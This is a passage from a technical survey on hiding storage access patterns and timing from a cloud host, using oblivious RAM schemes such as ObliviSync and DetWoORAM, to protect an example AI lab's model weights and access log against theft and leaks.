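Titanium is designed to withstand such cheating. It splits each piece of data and its authentication code among N servers, and reconstructing the data requires every server's part. If a server alters its part or supplies an old one, the honest servers detect the error and refuse to release the result. One honest server is enough to protect the files and the access patterns, even if all the others collude with dishonest users.

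*Snoopy* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2021) instead relies on enclaves at a single host. It collects requests for a short period and sends an equal number to each of several storage machines, adding dummy requests where necessary. Each machine then scans all its data once per batch. The equal batches are essential because if clients sent each request directly to the machine that held the right data, the host would learn which machine each user needed.

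| | GORAM | Metal | Titanium | Snoopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust assumption for hiding access patterns | One server follows the protocol | Two servers follow the protocol and don't collude | At least one of N servers is honest | The enclaves keep their contents secret |
| Protection against dishonest users | Covers the data but not access patterns | Covers both | Covers both, even if users collude with corrupt servers | Covers both if the operator adds access control |
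| Measured speed | Not comparable, but server work grows slowly with the number of files | 3.62 s per 64 KB file | 5.4 to 8.4 s per file of 4 to 16 KB | 92,000 requests a second for 160-byte objects |
| Useful data per second | – | 18 KB | About 2 KB | 15 MB |

The figures for Metal and Titanium come from stores of 1 million to 17 million files. On files of the same size, Titanium took three to four times as long as Metal, largely because it also authenticates the data. Snoopy's figure comes from 18 machines that held only two million objects, or 320 MB. Snoopy was still about 39 times slower than Redis, a widely used database that does not hide which objects are read, when Snoopy was allowed an average delay of one second.

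None of these systems could deliver weights at the 10 GB per second the example lab uses. Metal took 28.8 seconds to fetch a 1 MB file from a store of about a million files, and it handles one request at a time. At that rate, a 2 TB checkpoint would take 1.8 years. The systems are more plausible for the access log or small configuration files, where a wait of a few seconds matters less.

They also leave some traffic visible. Snoopy's host can see when each client sends requests and how many. Its security proof does not cover attacks where the host restores an old state of the enclave or extracts secrets through processor flaws. Titanium assumes that all files are the same size, and Chen and colleagues know of no efficient way to hide size completely without padding every file to the size of the largest.

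### Weave: a cheaper method for bulk analysis

An investigator sometimes needs to process a whole data set instead of looking up one record. *Weave* (Soleimani, Jia and Khandelwal, 2025) describes a system that does this with jobs in the style of MapReduce, a common way to divide an analysis among many machines. Machines called mappers read the data and label each record with a key. They send the records to other machines, called reducers, so that all records with the same key arrive at the same reducer.

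Suppose a lab used rented enclaves to count a day's 5,000 accesses by checkpoint, and 4,000 of them were to checkpoint 9. Even if the records were encrypted, the host would see that one reducer received most of the traffic. If the host already suspected that checkpoint 9 was popular, it could guess that this reducer was counting checkpoint 9's accesses. It could then see which mappers sent those records and, if each mapper handled the records from one site, learn which sites used the checkpoint.

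Weave prevents these inferences in two stages:

1. Each mapper sends its records to randomly chosen intermediate machines, which breaks the link between a record's origin and its key.
2. The intermediate machines estimate how common each key is from a 1% sample. They distribute the keys as evenly as they can and add fake records until every reducer receives the same number.

According to Soleimani and colleagues, Weave sends about three times as much data as an unprotected system, but on a cluster of 20 machines it added less than 40% to the running time. The factor of three stays constant as the data grows, whereas the overhead of earlier oblivious systems for analysis rises with the logarithm of the data's size. Weave was 4 to 10 times faster than those systems in the published evaluation.

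Weave gains this speed by giving up generality. It doesn't support private lookups of individual blocks, so it can't replace an ORAM for loading a checkpoint. It assumes the host watches the traffic between machines without altering it, and that the enclaves protect what happens inside them.

Like vCause, Weave would be more useful for the activity logs of the machines that hold decrypted weights than for the small access log. Unlike with vCause, only the enclaves would read those logs. But Weave does not prove that the results are complete, and combining it with vCause would take further research.

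### Software that a lab could try

At least two free programs put Path ORAM on top of ordinary cloud storage. McMillion wrote one of them, UtahFS, while working at Cloudflare. It encrypts files, splits them into blocks of up to 32 KB and can store them with several commercial providers. ORAM is optional because it slows the system down. UtahFS also keeps a Merkle tree and a version number on the user's device, so it can detect rollbacks but not split views. McMillion describes it as a proof of concept that Cloudflare does not use in production.

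*Oramfs* (Amiet, 2021) announces a similar Linux program from Kudelski Security. The program works with any remote storage that a user can mount as a local folder, and presents the contents as a normal file system. The first release, in June 2021, included a simple version of Path ORAM, and Amiet planned to add faster schemes. The default store is 16 MB, but users can choose a larger one.

Both programs are better suited to experiments with a small log than to terabytes of weights. At UtahFS's default block size, the lab's 24 TB would become 750 million blocks. Both also protect the store with a single password, so a lab with forty users would have to run either program on a gateway and control access there.

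## Synchronising the log without revealing when it changes

The access log is much easier to hide than the weights because nobody has to read it from the host. Two years of the example log take up 3.65 GB, so each of the lab's three sites can keep a complete copy and search it locally. The host keeps another copy and passes on changes, as Dropbox does with a shared folder, so it sees writes but not reads.

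The writes can still reveal which stored files changed, how much changed and when. *Write-only ORAM* hides which files changed. A system called ObliviSync builds on it and also hides the amount and the timing, by uploading the same amount of data at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed.

### Write-only ORAM

*Toward Robust Hidden Volumes using Write-Only Oblivious RAM* (Blass, Mayberry and colleagues, 2014) presents a scheme for encrypted hard disks that an intruder may copy on several occasions. The copies don't show what the owner read in between, so the scheme needs to hide only writes. The paper shows that the traffic per write can then stay constant however large the store grows. The logarithmic lower bound for full ORAM doesn't apply, because its proof relies on hiding what the client reads back.

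To store N blocks, the client sets up 2N encrypted slots, so at least half of them are always free. It keeps a local map of which slot holds the current version of each block. A write takes four steps:

1. The client picks k slots at random from all 2N.
2. It puts the new block into one of the free slots it picked.
3. It re-encrypts the current blocks in the other slots and fills any remaining free slots with random data.
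4. It updates the local map.

Suppose a store has four blocks, A to D, in eight slots. The client wants to replace B with a new version, B′, and picks slots 1, 4 and 7:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | free | A | free | free | B | free | C | D |
| After | B′ | A | free | free | old B | free | C | D |

The host sees slots 1, 4 and 7 change to new unreadable data, and any other write could have produced the same three changes. The client does not change slot 5, but the map no longer points there, so the slot counts as free the next time the client picks it.

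If the client picks slots 2, 7 and 8, it finds no room. Each slot is full with probability at most one half, so with k = 3 this happens in up to one write in eight. Making such a failure practically impossible would take dozens of slots per write. In *Applied Crypto Highlights*, Mayberry describes a more efficient solution in which the client keeps blocks that did not fit in a local buffer and writes several at once when it picks more than one free slot.

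On average, k/2 of the slots are free. With k = 2, the client would find one free slot for each new block, leaving none to spare for clearing the buffer after unlucky draws. With k = 3, it finds 1.5, which keeps the buffer short. *Deterministic, Stash-Free Write-Only ORAM* (Roche and Choi, 2017) puts the probability that more than 50 blocks are waiting at no more than 2⁻⁶⁴.

The client must not favour free slots when it picks. A later scheme, DataLair, did so to save traffic, and Roche and Choi showed that this leaks information. In the example, slot 1 is full after the write, so DataLair would be less likely to pick it again. If the client then updated B again, slot 1 would become free and DataLair would be more likely to pick it. Over several writes, the host could tell whether the client kept changing the same block. DataLair's designers acknowledged the flaw and proposed a fix.

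Even a correct write-only ORAM makes sequences of writes look alike only if they have the same number of writes, so it doesn't hide how many records the lab writes or when.

### How ObliviSync stores files

*ObliviSync* (Aviv, Choi and colleagues, 2016) turns write-only ORAM into a file system for services such as Dropbox, iCloud Drive and Google Drive. The user works in what looks like an ordinary folder. ObliviSync translates its contents into encrypted files of equal size in a second folder, which the cloud service synchronises. Any number of devices can run a read-only client, but only one at a time can run the client that also writes.

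Each encrypted file has size B and contains a *block pair*, two blocks of size B/2. ObliviSync splits the user's files into fragments that each fill a block, except that a file's last fragment may be shorter. Short fragments share blocks. ObliviSync can move them between the two blocks of a pair without changing their addresses, so it can pack them into one block and free the other. Without this repacking, short fragments might occupy part of every block and leave no room for full-block fragments.

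The *file table* serves as the local map. For each of the user's files, it lists in order the blocks that hold the file's fragments. Each block records which files its fragments belong to. If the table no longer lists a block for one of those files, that file's fragment in the block is out of date and ObliviSync can overwrite it.

Changing a file usually changes the table too. ObliviSync keeps the top level of the table and its most recent entries in a *superblock*, one encrypted file that never moves. It rewrites the superblock at every upload, so the host learns nothing from seeing it change.

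New data first enters a *write buffer* on the writing device. The user can read it there immediately, before ObliviSync has uploaded it.

### One sync

ObliviSync uploads data once per *epoch*, a fixed interval that the user chooses. Each sync has four steps:

1. **Choose.** The writing client picks k encrypted files at random and decrypts them.
2. **Find free space.** It looks up their fragments in the file table to find the ones that are out of date.
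3. **Re-pack.** It leaves current full blocks where they are, packs short fragments together and fills the free space from the buffer. Changes to folders go first, and then the oldest data.
4. **Re-encrypt.** It encrypts the k files and the superblock again. It holds them until the timer signals the end of the epoch, so that the upload time doesn't reveal how long the packing took.

If the buffer is empty, the client performs a *dummy write*, following the same steps but uploading the old data re-encrypted. If the buffer contains more than the k files can hold, the rest waits for a later epoch. In either case, the host sees k random files and the superblock change.

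A reading client finds a fragment in the local copy by decrypting at most three blocks: the superblock, a lower part of the file table if necessary, and the block with the data. If an investigator instead fetched a single file through the service's website, the host would see which one. Aviv and colleagues note that hiding such partial downloads would require a full ORAM.

Readers see the old version of a file until every changed fragment has arrived, so they never see a half-updated file. But if a lab wrote all its log records to one growing file and the buffer had a backlog, some fragment might always be waiting there, and readers would see none of the new records. The lab could avoid this by starting a new file every hour.

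### What the host cannot tell apart

Aviv and colleagues define security in terms of an *(L, t)-fsequence*, a series of changes that modifies at most L bytes in total, with the last change at or before time t. The L bytes include changes to the file system's own tables. A system is *write-only strongly oblivious* with running time T if it meets two conditions for any two such sequences:

- It finishes both within time T, except with negligible probability.
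- The host cannot feasibly tell from the uploads which of the two took place.

For example, with L = 10 MB and t = 24 hours, a day of 5,000 evenly spaced accesses must look the same to the host as a day with 3,000 accesses in one hour, or a day with none. The usual definition of write-only ORAM would let the host tell all three apart.

ObliviSync meets the second condition because its choice of files and its upload times never depend on the buffer. The proof assumes that each sync finishes before its epoch ends. The first condition depends on how quickly the buffer clears.

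### How long data can wait

The first theorem in *ObliviSync* bounds this delay. Let N be the number of encrypted files, m the amount of current data in them and s the amount waiting in the buffer, both in bytes. If current and waiting data together fill at most a quarter of the store, so that

m + s ≤ NB/4,

then the expected number of syncs until the buffer is empty is at most

4s/(Bk).

The proof compares the chosen files before and after a sync. If something remains in the buffer afterwards, each of the k files must be at least half full, because otherwise another fragment would have fitted. Together they hold at least kB/2 bytes. Before the sync, they held less than kB/4 bytes on average, because current data filled less than a quarter of the store. The sync therefore moved at least kB/4 bytes out of the buffer on average, and dividing s by this amount gives the bound.

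An average doesn't exclude long delays, so the theorem also bounds their probability. After

48s/(Bk) + 18r

syncs, the probability that the buffer is still not empty is at most e⁻ʳ. The proof calls a sync productive if it empties the buffer or removes at least kB/8 bytes. Each sync is productive with a probability of at least one third, and 8s/(Bk) productive syncs are enough to empty the buffer. The bound allows for six times as many syncs, plus 18r more to make a shortfall unlikely. Greater certainty therefore costs a fixed number of extra syncs, however much data is waiting. The bounds also don't depend on the number or sizes of the user's files.

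The second theorem combines the two conditions. It states that ObliviSync is write-only strongly oblivious with running time

T = t + d · (48L/(Bk) + 18λ),

where d is the length of an epoch and λ is the security parameter, which sets how small the chance of failure must be. (Aviv and colleagues use the letter t for both the epoch length and the time of the last change.) If a backlog takes longer than T to clear, readers wait longer for their data, but the uploads look the same to the host.

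### The example lab's log

If the lab uses 1 MB encrypted files, k = 3 and one-minute epochs, it uploads three random files and the superblock every minute, 4 MB in all. That is 5.76 GB a day to carry 5 MB of access records, more than 1,000 times as much data.

The uploads are modest in absolute terms. They average 67 KB a second and total 2.1 TB a year, about as much data as loading a 2 TB checkpoint once. Each site that keeps a copy also has to download 5.76 GB a day.

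About 3.5 records (3.5 KB) arrive each minute on average. By the theorem, a sync clears at least 750 KB in expectation when there is a backlog, so most records should leave in the next upload. If a whole day's records had piled up, s would be 5 MB and the expected time to clear them would be at most 4 × 5/3 = 6.7 syncs, or about 7 minutes. For r = 20, the chance that records are still waiting after 80 + 360 = 440 syncs, or 7 hours and 20 minutes, is at most about two in a billion. The 18r term accounts for 360 of those syncs, so the bound depends more on how small we require that chance to be than on the size of the backlog.

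The lab could reduce the traffic by choosing other settings:

| Encrypted file size | Epoch | Upload per day | Expected time to clear a day's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1 minute | 5.76 GB | At most 7 minutes |
| 1 MB | 10 minutes | 576 MB | At most 67 minutes |
| 100 KB | 1 minute | 576 MB | At most 67 minutes |

The smaller files seem the better way to save, because a new record still waits only about a minute when there is no backlog, but they make the store harder to manage. Under the one-quarter rule, the two-year log needs 14.6 GB of storage, or 14,600 files of 1 MB compared with 146,000 files of 100 KB. The lab should create all the files at the start, or the host will see the store grow with the log.

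If the key server waited for the next epoch's upload before releasing a key, it could delay every access by a minute or more. The lab could instead count a record as stored once two of its own sites have saved it, and treat the host's copy as a backup. An insider who controlled both sites could still delete the record before the next upload.

Hiding when a database is used would require continuous dummy operations, and in *Aspire*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider that overhead too high for most applications. Their encrypted database deliberately reveals its size and the time, number and type of operations. They argue that known attacks on encrypted databases exploit links between the traffic and the stored data, and they list none that relies on this operational information alone.

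The argument is weaker for an access log. Nie and colleagues consider attacks that try to recover queries or data, but a lab's host could benefit just from learning that activity had doubled on a Sunday. Nie and colleagues also accept that an observer who knows a user's habits may guess a query from its timing. And a 5 MB daily log is small enough that constant traffic is practical.

### What the experiments found

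Aviv and colleagues tested a Python prototype with 1,024 encrypted files of 1 MB. They added 920 files of 1 MB at once and counted the epochs until a reading client could see them. With k = 3, the first quarter of the added files took about 120 epochs to appear. In that time, the writing client uploaded 480 MB, roughly twice the 230 MB it delivered.

Progress was steady until the store was about a third full. It then slowed sharply because the client found fewer and fewer free blocks. A larger k postponed the slowdown but required more traffic per epoch.

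In another test, 250 MB of data took about 100 epochs to arrive, whether as 1 MB files or as 4,179 files of realistic sizes, one of which was 144 MB. This is well below 333, the theorem's bound on the expected number of syncs for that much data.

When Aviv and colleagues added one file at a time, each file took about one epoch to arrive while the store was fairly empty, and at most five when it was nearly full. This test is the closest to how a log is used, because a log receives a little data at a time. When they changed an average of 1 MB per write, the buffer never exceeded about 2 MB, even with the store 75% full.

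Finally, they ran the prototype over Dropbox with k = 3 and epochs of ten seconds. They compared it with EncFS, which encrypts each file separately and hides neither file sizes nor access patterns:

| Time until a second computer could read the data | EncFS | ObliviSync |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 MB, added all at once | Within 100 s | About 800 s, plus one or two epochs |
| A single 1 MB file | Just under 5 s | Typically about 15 s, at most 30 s |

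Shorter epochs didn't work reliably because Dropbox limited how fast its software processed changes. One-minute epochs would give the example lab more time for such delays, but other storage services might have different limits.

### Writing in order instead of at random

Later designs place data more simply. Roche and Choi noticed that placing data in random slots mainly hides reads, which a write-only ORAM doesn't need to do. Their scheme, DetWoORAM, writes in a fixed order and needs no buffer for blocks that couldn't be placed.

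DetWoORAM divides the store into a main area and a holding area. The client writes each new block to the next slot of the holding area. With each write, it also updates the next part of the main area with the newest versions of the blocks that belong there. By the time the client returns to a slot in the holding area, it has already copied that slot's block to the main area and can safely overwrite it. The order of writes doesn't depend on the data and so reveals nothing about it.

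If the holding area is twice the size of the main area, each new block requires writing exactly two blocks' worth of data: the block itself, half a block of refreshed data and half a block for the map. In sequential tests on a solid-state drive, a version without this exact layout wrote 49.7 MB a second. Roche and Choi's implementation of the scheme by Blass and colleagues wrote 2.6 MB a second, and ordinary disk encryption wrote 505.4 MB.

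*SqORAM* (Chakraborti and Sion, 2020) also writes sequentially, because random placement cancels much of the theoretical advantage of write-only ORAM on real disks. When the client stores its map remotely, DetWoORAM needs more exchanges with the server as the store grows, while the scheme in *A Constant Round Write-Only ORAM* (2020) needs a constant number. This matters little for the example lab because its map is small enough to keep at every site. *Data Structures for Private Token Transfers in TEE-Based Networks* (2026) discusses buffered, batched writes as a way to hide transfers of digital tokens.

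An access log may not need an ORAM. ORAM hides which existing block has changed, but a log only adds records at the end. The lab could upload a new encrypted 64 KB file every minute, containing any records that had arrived and random data to fill the rest. The host would see an upload of the same size whether or not there were new records. The uploads would total 92 MB a day instead of 5.76 GB, and the stored files would grow by 34 GB a year regardless of activity. If 200 machines requested keys at once, uploading their records would take four minutes.

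This simpler design keeps the epochs, buffer and dummy writes of ObliviSync but gives up the ability to edit files and reuse their space. It also works with storage that forbids overwriting, which RAND recommends for logs from its second security level upwards. ObliviSync overwrites old files at every sync, so the host cannot make them permanent, and an insider who controlled the writing client could use ordinary syncs to replace old records. The simpler design is an extrapolation, and no one appears to have tested it for access records.

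Hiding when a log receives entries is an older idea. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) sends security alerts from computers that an intruder may already control. It can conceal that a computer has raised an alert, so the intruder can't learn from the traffic which actions triggered one.

### A shared key and a well-behaved host

ObliviSync assumes that the host follows the protocol, so it has no defence of its own against a host that returns last week's files. To detect such a rollback, the lab would have to store its signed records and Merkle tree inside ObliviSync and compare tree heads outside it.

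All ObliviSync clients also share one secret key, so an auditor who needs only March's records would receive access to the whole log. Because the same key encrypts and decrypts, a reader could also produce valid-looking files, and only the folder's permissions would prevent their upload. The lab can limit the damage by encrypting the records with its daily keys before they enter ObliviSync. The shared key would then reveal the number of records and their arrival times, but not their contents.

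Replacing the shared key when a reader leaves is slow. At three random files a minute, ordinary syncs would take about five weeks to rewrite all 14,600 files under a new key. Uploading everything at once would be faster, but the host would notice. Neither method protects copies that the host has already made.

Chow, Fech and colleagues study a stricter setting, in which a database owner gives each client permission to read or write particular entries. Access patterns must stay hidden from the other clients as well as the server. This setting would suit a log with many restricted readers, but it rules out many of the usual ORAM techniques.

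### More than one writer

All three of the example lab's sites produce access records. ObliviSync allows only one writing client at a time, and Aviv and colleagues leave it to other software to enforce this. If two sites wrote at once, each would upload its own superblock. The later one would replace the earlier one, and readers could no longer find the records that only the earlier one listed.

The simplest solution is to let one key server write the whole log, with the other sites sending it their records over connections that the host doesn't control. A backup machine must be ready to take over, with a copy of the buffer so that no waiting records are lost. DetWoORAM would make the handover easier, because a new writer needs little more than the encryption key and a few counters.

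A trusted proxy does the same job for general storage. *Cloak* (2026) places one between the clients and the cloud to hide reads as well as writes, and reports overheads as low as 1.1 times those of unencrypted storage on real workloads. But like the gateway for the weights, the proxy sees everyone's requests.

Several writers could instead share a queue. Trimananda, Younis and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Smart Home Devices against Compromised Cloud Servers*, built such a system, called Fidelius, for thermostats, lights and phones. The server stores a numbered chain of encrypted messages, all the same size, and each client rebuilds the data from the chain. Adding a message works as follows:

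1. The client downloads any new messages and checks that they fit the chain.
2. It sends its own message with the next number and a keyed checksum of the previous message.
3. If another client has already used that number, the server rejects the message and returns the newer ones.
4. The client includes them and tries again.

A client uploads after every download, even if it has nothing new to add, so the server can't distinguish reading from writing. Fidelius is also designed to handle a malicious server. In tests, clients detected when the server gave several messages the same number, inserted a rejected message or swapped numbers. The server can still show different histories to separate groups of clients.

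The time of each request remains visible unless the clients follow a fixed schedule. The example lab could have its sites write at 0, 20 and 40 seconds past each minute, which would also prevent them from competing for the same number. Fidelius drops the oldest message when the queue is full, and clients must copy anything they still need into a new one. A log needs all its records, so the lab would have to enlarge the queue regularly. Every client also holds the same keys, so one compromised machine exposes the whole system.

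Full ORAMs are more complicated when several clients use them at once. Mayberry, Blass and Noubir (2015), in *Multi-User Oblivious RAM Secure Against Malicious Servers*, point out that users have to exchange the latest state of the ORAM, and that a malicious server carrying these messages may tamper with them. *ConcurORAM* (2018) notes that clients who simply share their keys and keep the map on the server have to take turns. Its design lets clients work in parallel without a trusted proxy.

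*MVP-ORAM* (Vassantlal, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the locks that make one client wait for another. Each client may create a new version of the stored data, and later clients merge the versions. The system works even if just under a third of its servers are malicious. With ten servers and 50 simultaneous clients, it handled more than 350 accesses a second to 4 KB blocks, far more than the example lab needs.

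When two clients want the same block at the same time, their requests can reveal something about that block. Vassantlal and colleagues argue that no system on a network with unpredictable delays can both prevent such collisions and let every client proceed without waiting. Their stronger version hides collisions with dummy requests, but it is slower and relies on assumptions about timing. The amount of data also grows with the square of the number of clients active at once.

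An access log can avoid these conflicts, because the sites only add records and never need to edit each other's. Each site could write its own log and read the other two. *Talek* (2020) uses a similar arrangement for private group messages, with one writer and several readers per log. It hides communication patterns as long as the group's members and at least one server are uncompromised.

With three separate ObliviSync stores, the example lab would upload 17.3 GB a day, or 276 MB if it used the simpler 64 KB files. Each site would need its own signing key so that an insider at one could not forge another's records. The lab would also have to put events from different sites in order, and timestamps would usually be enough for that. If the sites also recorded one another's latest hashes, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest, the lab could tell which records came first even if a clock was wrong.

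## What timing still reveals

The log's uploads can follow a fixed schedule, but the lab's software normally reads the weights when somebody needs a checkpoint. ORAM hides which blocks the software reads but not when it reads them.

### Why ORAM security leaves out time

*Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (Haider, Khan and van Dijk, 2017) separates three things an observer of encrypted storage can see: the addresses requested, the time of each request, and the total running time. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's original definition of ORAM covers only the addresses. It requires two series of storage requests to have the same probability distribution whenever their lengths do.

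Haider and colleagues show how little this definition can guarantee by constructing a "bogus" ORAM. It sends the revealing requests unchanged, reads the whole series as one enormous number x, and adds dummy requests until it has sent x requests in total. Different series then always have different lengths, so the definition doesn't require them to be indistinguishable, and the scheme meets it while hiding nothing. Path ORAM meets a stricter definition, but that definition also leaves out timing.

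*DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what upload times can reveal. Sensors in an office building immediately back up every event to an encrypted database run by the building's administrator. One person enters at 7:00, and uploads arrive at 7:00:00, 7:00:10 and 7:00:20. The administrator knows that only the third floor has three sensors ten seconds' walk apart, and so learns where the person went without decrypting anything.

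The host can apply the same reasoning to a lab. Suppose the lab's gateway starts a long Path ORAM read at 2:10 on a Sunday morning. The host can't tell which checkpoint the lab is reading, but if only one of the forty users is connected to the lab's network at that hour, the host can guess who asked for it. If a job on the safety testers' account starts just as the read ends, the host can guess the project as well.

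The rate of requests can reveal as much as when they start. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues simulated a processor that reaches its main memory through Path ORAM. One test program made requests 80 times more often with one input than with another. They did not try to identify inputs from the request rates, so the experiment gives no success rate for an attack.

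Anyone who can read the encrypted store can detect accesses even without the storage logs. Every Path ORAM access rewrites the root of the tree, so an observer can fetch the root twice and check whether it has changed.

### What it costs to hide the time of a read

Wang and colleagues compare three simple policies for a growing database. Uploading each record on arrival reveals when it arrived. Uploading nothing after the initial setup reveals no timing, but the database never includes new data. Uploading at every time step, as ObliviSync does, keeps the database private and up to date but wastes traffic.

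For the example lab's log, the waste is only 92 MB a day with one 64 KB file a minute. For the weights it is far larger. The lab could download all twelve checkpoints at fixed times, whether or not anyone needs one:

| Full downloads per day | Data moved per day | Average wait for the next download to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 TB | 12 hours |
| 4 | 96 TB | 3 hours |
| 24 | 576 TB | 30 minutes |

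Each download then takes another 40 minutes at 10 GB a second.

*Cloak*, the proxy-based storage system, also sends batches of fixed size at fixed intervals. Otherwise, it would send more batches whenever the clients' requests didn't fit the expected pattern, and the host could learn from the volume. The paper describes a constant rate as the simplest option but the one with the most overhead. To reduce the overhead, it suggests rounding the traffic up to a power of two or adding random noise.

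Wang and colleagues developed the noise approach for uploads. In one of their methods, the client counts the new records at regular intervals, adds a random positive or negative number to the count, and uploads that many. It fills any shortfall with dummies and keeps any excess for later. The method satisfies *differential privacy*. If D and D′ are two histories that differ by one record, and O is any set of upload patterns, then

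Pr[pattern from D is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[pattern from D′ is in O],

where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the uploads can change the host's odds that one particular access took place by a factor of at most 1.11. In tests on New York taxi records, the noisy methods performed up to 5.72 times better than uploading at every time step.

The guarantee weakens quickly when records are linked, because the factor grows to e^(lε) for l linked records. At ε = 0.1, if 200 machines request keys for the same launch, the factor is e²⁰, or almost 500 million, which provides no meaningful protection. With hourly uploads, the lab has about 208 records to send in an average hour, and the noise typically shifts that count by about ten, which is too little to hide a launch that raises it to 408.

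Noise is therefore a good way for a lab to hide single accesses, but not launches. For the log, constant uploads hide both, and their overhead is low enough to be practical.

### How a fixed schedule can fail

A schedule protects the lab only if uploads go out on time. Aviv and colleagues warn that if an ObliviSync upload takes longer than its epoch, the host or anyone watching the network will notice. They consider the leak relatively minor, since it may show only that the client's computer is busier than usual. That could be sensitive for a lab, because a key server is busiest during a launch. The uploading software should therefore run on a machine that does nothing else. With the simpler 64 KB design, it could also keep a spare file of random data ready to send if the real file isn't finished in time. The records would then wait one more minute.

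A missing upload can reveal as much as a late one. *Flat ORAM* (2016) describes this problem in a write-only ORAM that makes one access per interval. If the client writes, reads and writes again, the host sees a gap between two writes and concludes that the client was reading. The solution is to update the storage in every interval, even when the client only wants to read. The example lab's sites read from their own copies, so normal searches cause no gap, but a site that pauses its uploads while it restores a damaged copy would create one.

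Clients that go offline cause longer gaps. Research & Development World illustrates this with Vuvuzela, a private messaging system. If only Alice and Bob send messages to the server, an observer can conclude that they are talking to each other, so all users have to send messages regularly, even empty ones. A lab that uploaded its log from an employee's laptop would reveal that person's working hours. An always-on server with a standby is safer, though an outage that affects both will still be visible.

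If each of the lab's three sites uploads its own log on a separate schedule, the host can count the sites, and it will see a fourth stream when the lab opens another office. It can also tell which site a late upload came from. To prevent this, the lab could send everything through one uploader, or run six streams from the start and fill three with dummies. Six streams of 64 KB files would total 553 MB a day. The six streams should also share a network address, or their addresses may still show which ones come from real offices.

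A regular request rate doesn't hide when a transfer ends. Haider and colleagues point out that periodic access moves the leak from the times of individual requests to the total running time. A 2 TB checkpoint takes 10.2 hours through Path ORAM and a 1 TB checkpoint takes half as long, even if every block arrives on schedule. The lab can round the duration up by continuing with dummy requests. Always continuing to the next full hour reduces the number of possible end times in a day from 86,400, one for each second, to 24.

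### How much an adaptive schedule can leak

A lab that pays for eight full downloads a day but usually needs one may want to adjust the rate. Fletcher and colleagues limit what such adjustments can reveal by counting the timing patterns that an observer could possibly see. If the system chooses one of R rates at each of E decision points, there are R^E possible patterns. An observer who sees one of them learns at most

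log₂(R^E) = E · log₂ R bits.

With a single fixed rate, R = 1 and the timing leaks nothing. If the lab decides each midnight whether to make one, two, four or eight downloads the next day, the timing leaks up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits a day, or 730 bits a year. The bound doesn't depend on which four rates the lab allows or how it chooses among them.

It does depend on several assumptions:

- The lab fixes the list of rates and the decision times in advance, and keeps to one rate between decisions.
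- The host can't distinguish dummy requests from real ones.
- The observer sees the process only once. If a malicious host can make the same computation run N times with different timing, the limit is N times as high.
- Other channels are counted separately and added. In the processor that Fletcher and colleagues studied, the time at which a program ends can reveal up to 62 more bits.

A manual change violates the first assumption. If an engineer can switch to one of the other three rates once a day, at any minute, there are 1,440 × 3 possible changes. Counting no change, that makes 4,321 patterns, or about 12 bits instead of 2. Emergency changes should therefore wait for the next scheduled decision.

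The bound also doesn't restrict which bits leak. If the lab chooses eight downloads only in the week before a launch, one bit is enough to reveal the launch. Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an observer can sometimes learn more than the bound suggests. Suppose eight projects are equally likely to be active on a given day, and the lab uses its faster rate only for project 5. By the formula, the choice between two rates leaks at most one bit. Yet on one day in eight, the host learns three bits because it can tell which project is active. On the other days, it learns only that project 5 is inactive.

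Making fewer rate decisions leaks less, but the rate adjusts more slowly. In the simulations, 16 decisions among four rates limited the leak to 32 bits, and programs ran 20% slower than with an ORAM that had no timing protection. A fixed rate that gave the same speed used 34% more power. Halving the leak to 16 bits reduced speed by another 5%.

Fletcher and colleagues achieved these low totals by making each period at least twice as long as the one before. Over two years, a lab that started with a one-day period and doubled it each time would make ten decisions and leak at most 20 bits. But it would make its last decision after 511 days, and that decision would have to suit the remaining seven months, which is too rigid for a lab with changing projects.

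### Matching storage with everything else the host sees

The administrator in the office building needed a floor plan as well as the upload times. A cloud host has much more information to compare with storage events. It may carry the lab's network traffic, start its computing jobs, measure the power its machines use and bill for each of these services. If the host keeps itemised bills, it can make the comparison years later.

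A single match in timing between a job and an access is usually weak evidence that the two are linked. The example lab averages about one access every 17 seconds, so if accesses come at random, the chance that at least one falls within 17 seconds after a job starts is 63%. At night, with one access an hour, the chance is only 0.5%, so a match is much stronger evidence. Rare events, such as a full load of a checkpoint, stand out at any time of day.

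Repetition makes weak evidence strong. Suppose the host wants to know which of the forty users is behind a series of unusual reads, and can see who is connected to the lab's network during each one. The person responsible is always connected. If each of the other 39 is connected during a quarter of the reads, independently of one another, then after n reads the expected number who were present every time is

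39 × (1/4)ⁿ.

That is about ten people after one read, 2.4 after two and 0.04 after five. Real colleagues keep similar hours, so the host would probably need more reads, and it might never tell apart two people who always work together.

Designs for oblivious storage may exclude this kind of evidence by assumption. *Cloak* assumes that the adversary can't watch traffic between the clients and the proxy or measure response times. The proxy answers some reads at once from its own memory, while others wait for the next batch, so someone who could time the answers might learn that a client had asked for recently used data. The assumption is plausible if the clients and the proxy are both on the lab's premises, but not if the host carries the traffic between them.

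Fixed schedules still help, because if storage events never vary, the host can't match them with anything. But they remove only one of the host's sources of information. If 200 rented machines start work at 9:00, the host knows a large job has begun, however regular the uploads and downloads are.

### Alarms that cannot wait for the next upload

Delaying log uploads helps privacy but weakens security. If the theft-detection software reads the log only after the host has passed it on, it cannot raise an alarm until the next upload. Without a limit on outgoing traffic, a thief copying weights at 10 GB a second could take 600 GB in a one-minute epoch, more than the entire 0.5 TB compressed model. At the 10 MB a second limit considered earlier, the thief would get only 600 MB, so a lab with strict limits can tolerate a slower alarm.

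A backlog lengthens the delay. A 64 KB file holds 64 records, so an insider who first made 6,400 harmless requests could delay the suspicious record by 100 minutes if records leave in order of arrival. The lab should send alarms first, which doesn't change what the host sees.

Sending each alert immediately avoids the wait but shows that something has happened, even if the alert is encrypted. PillarBox, the alert system mentioned earlier, can prevent this leak.

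Juels, Triandopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Methods and apparatus for secure, stealthy and reliable transmission of alert messages*, a patent by PillarBox's developers, propose a *heartbeat*, a message of constant size that each machine sends at regular intervals:

1. The machine encrypts every alert with a key that changes continually, and puts it in a buffer with a fixed number of places.
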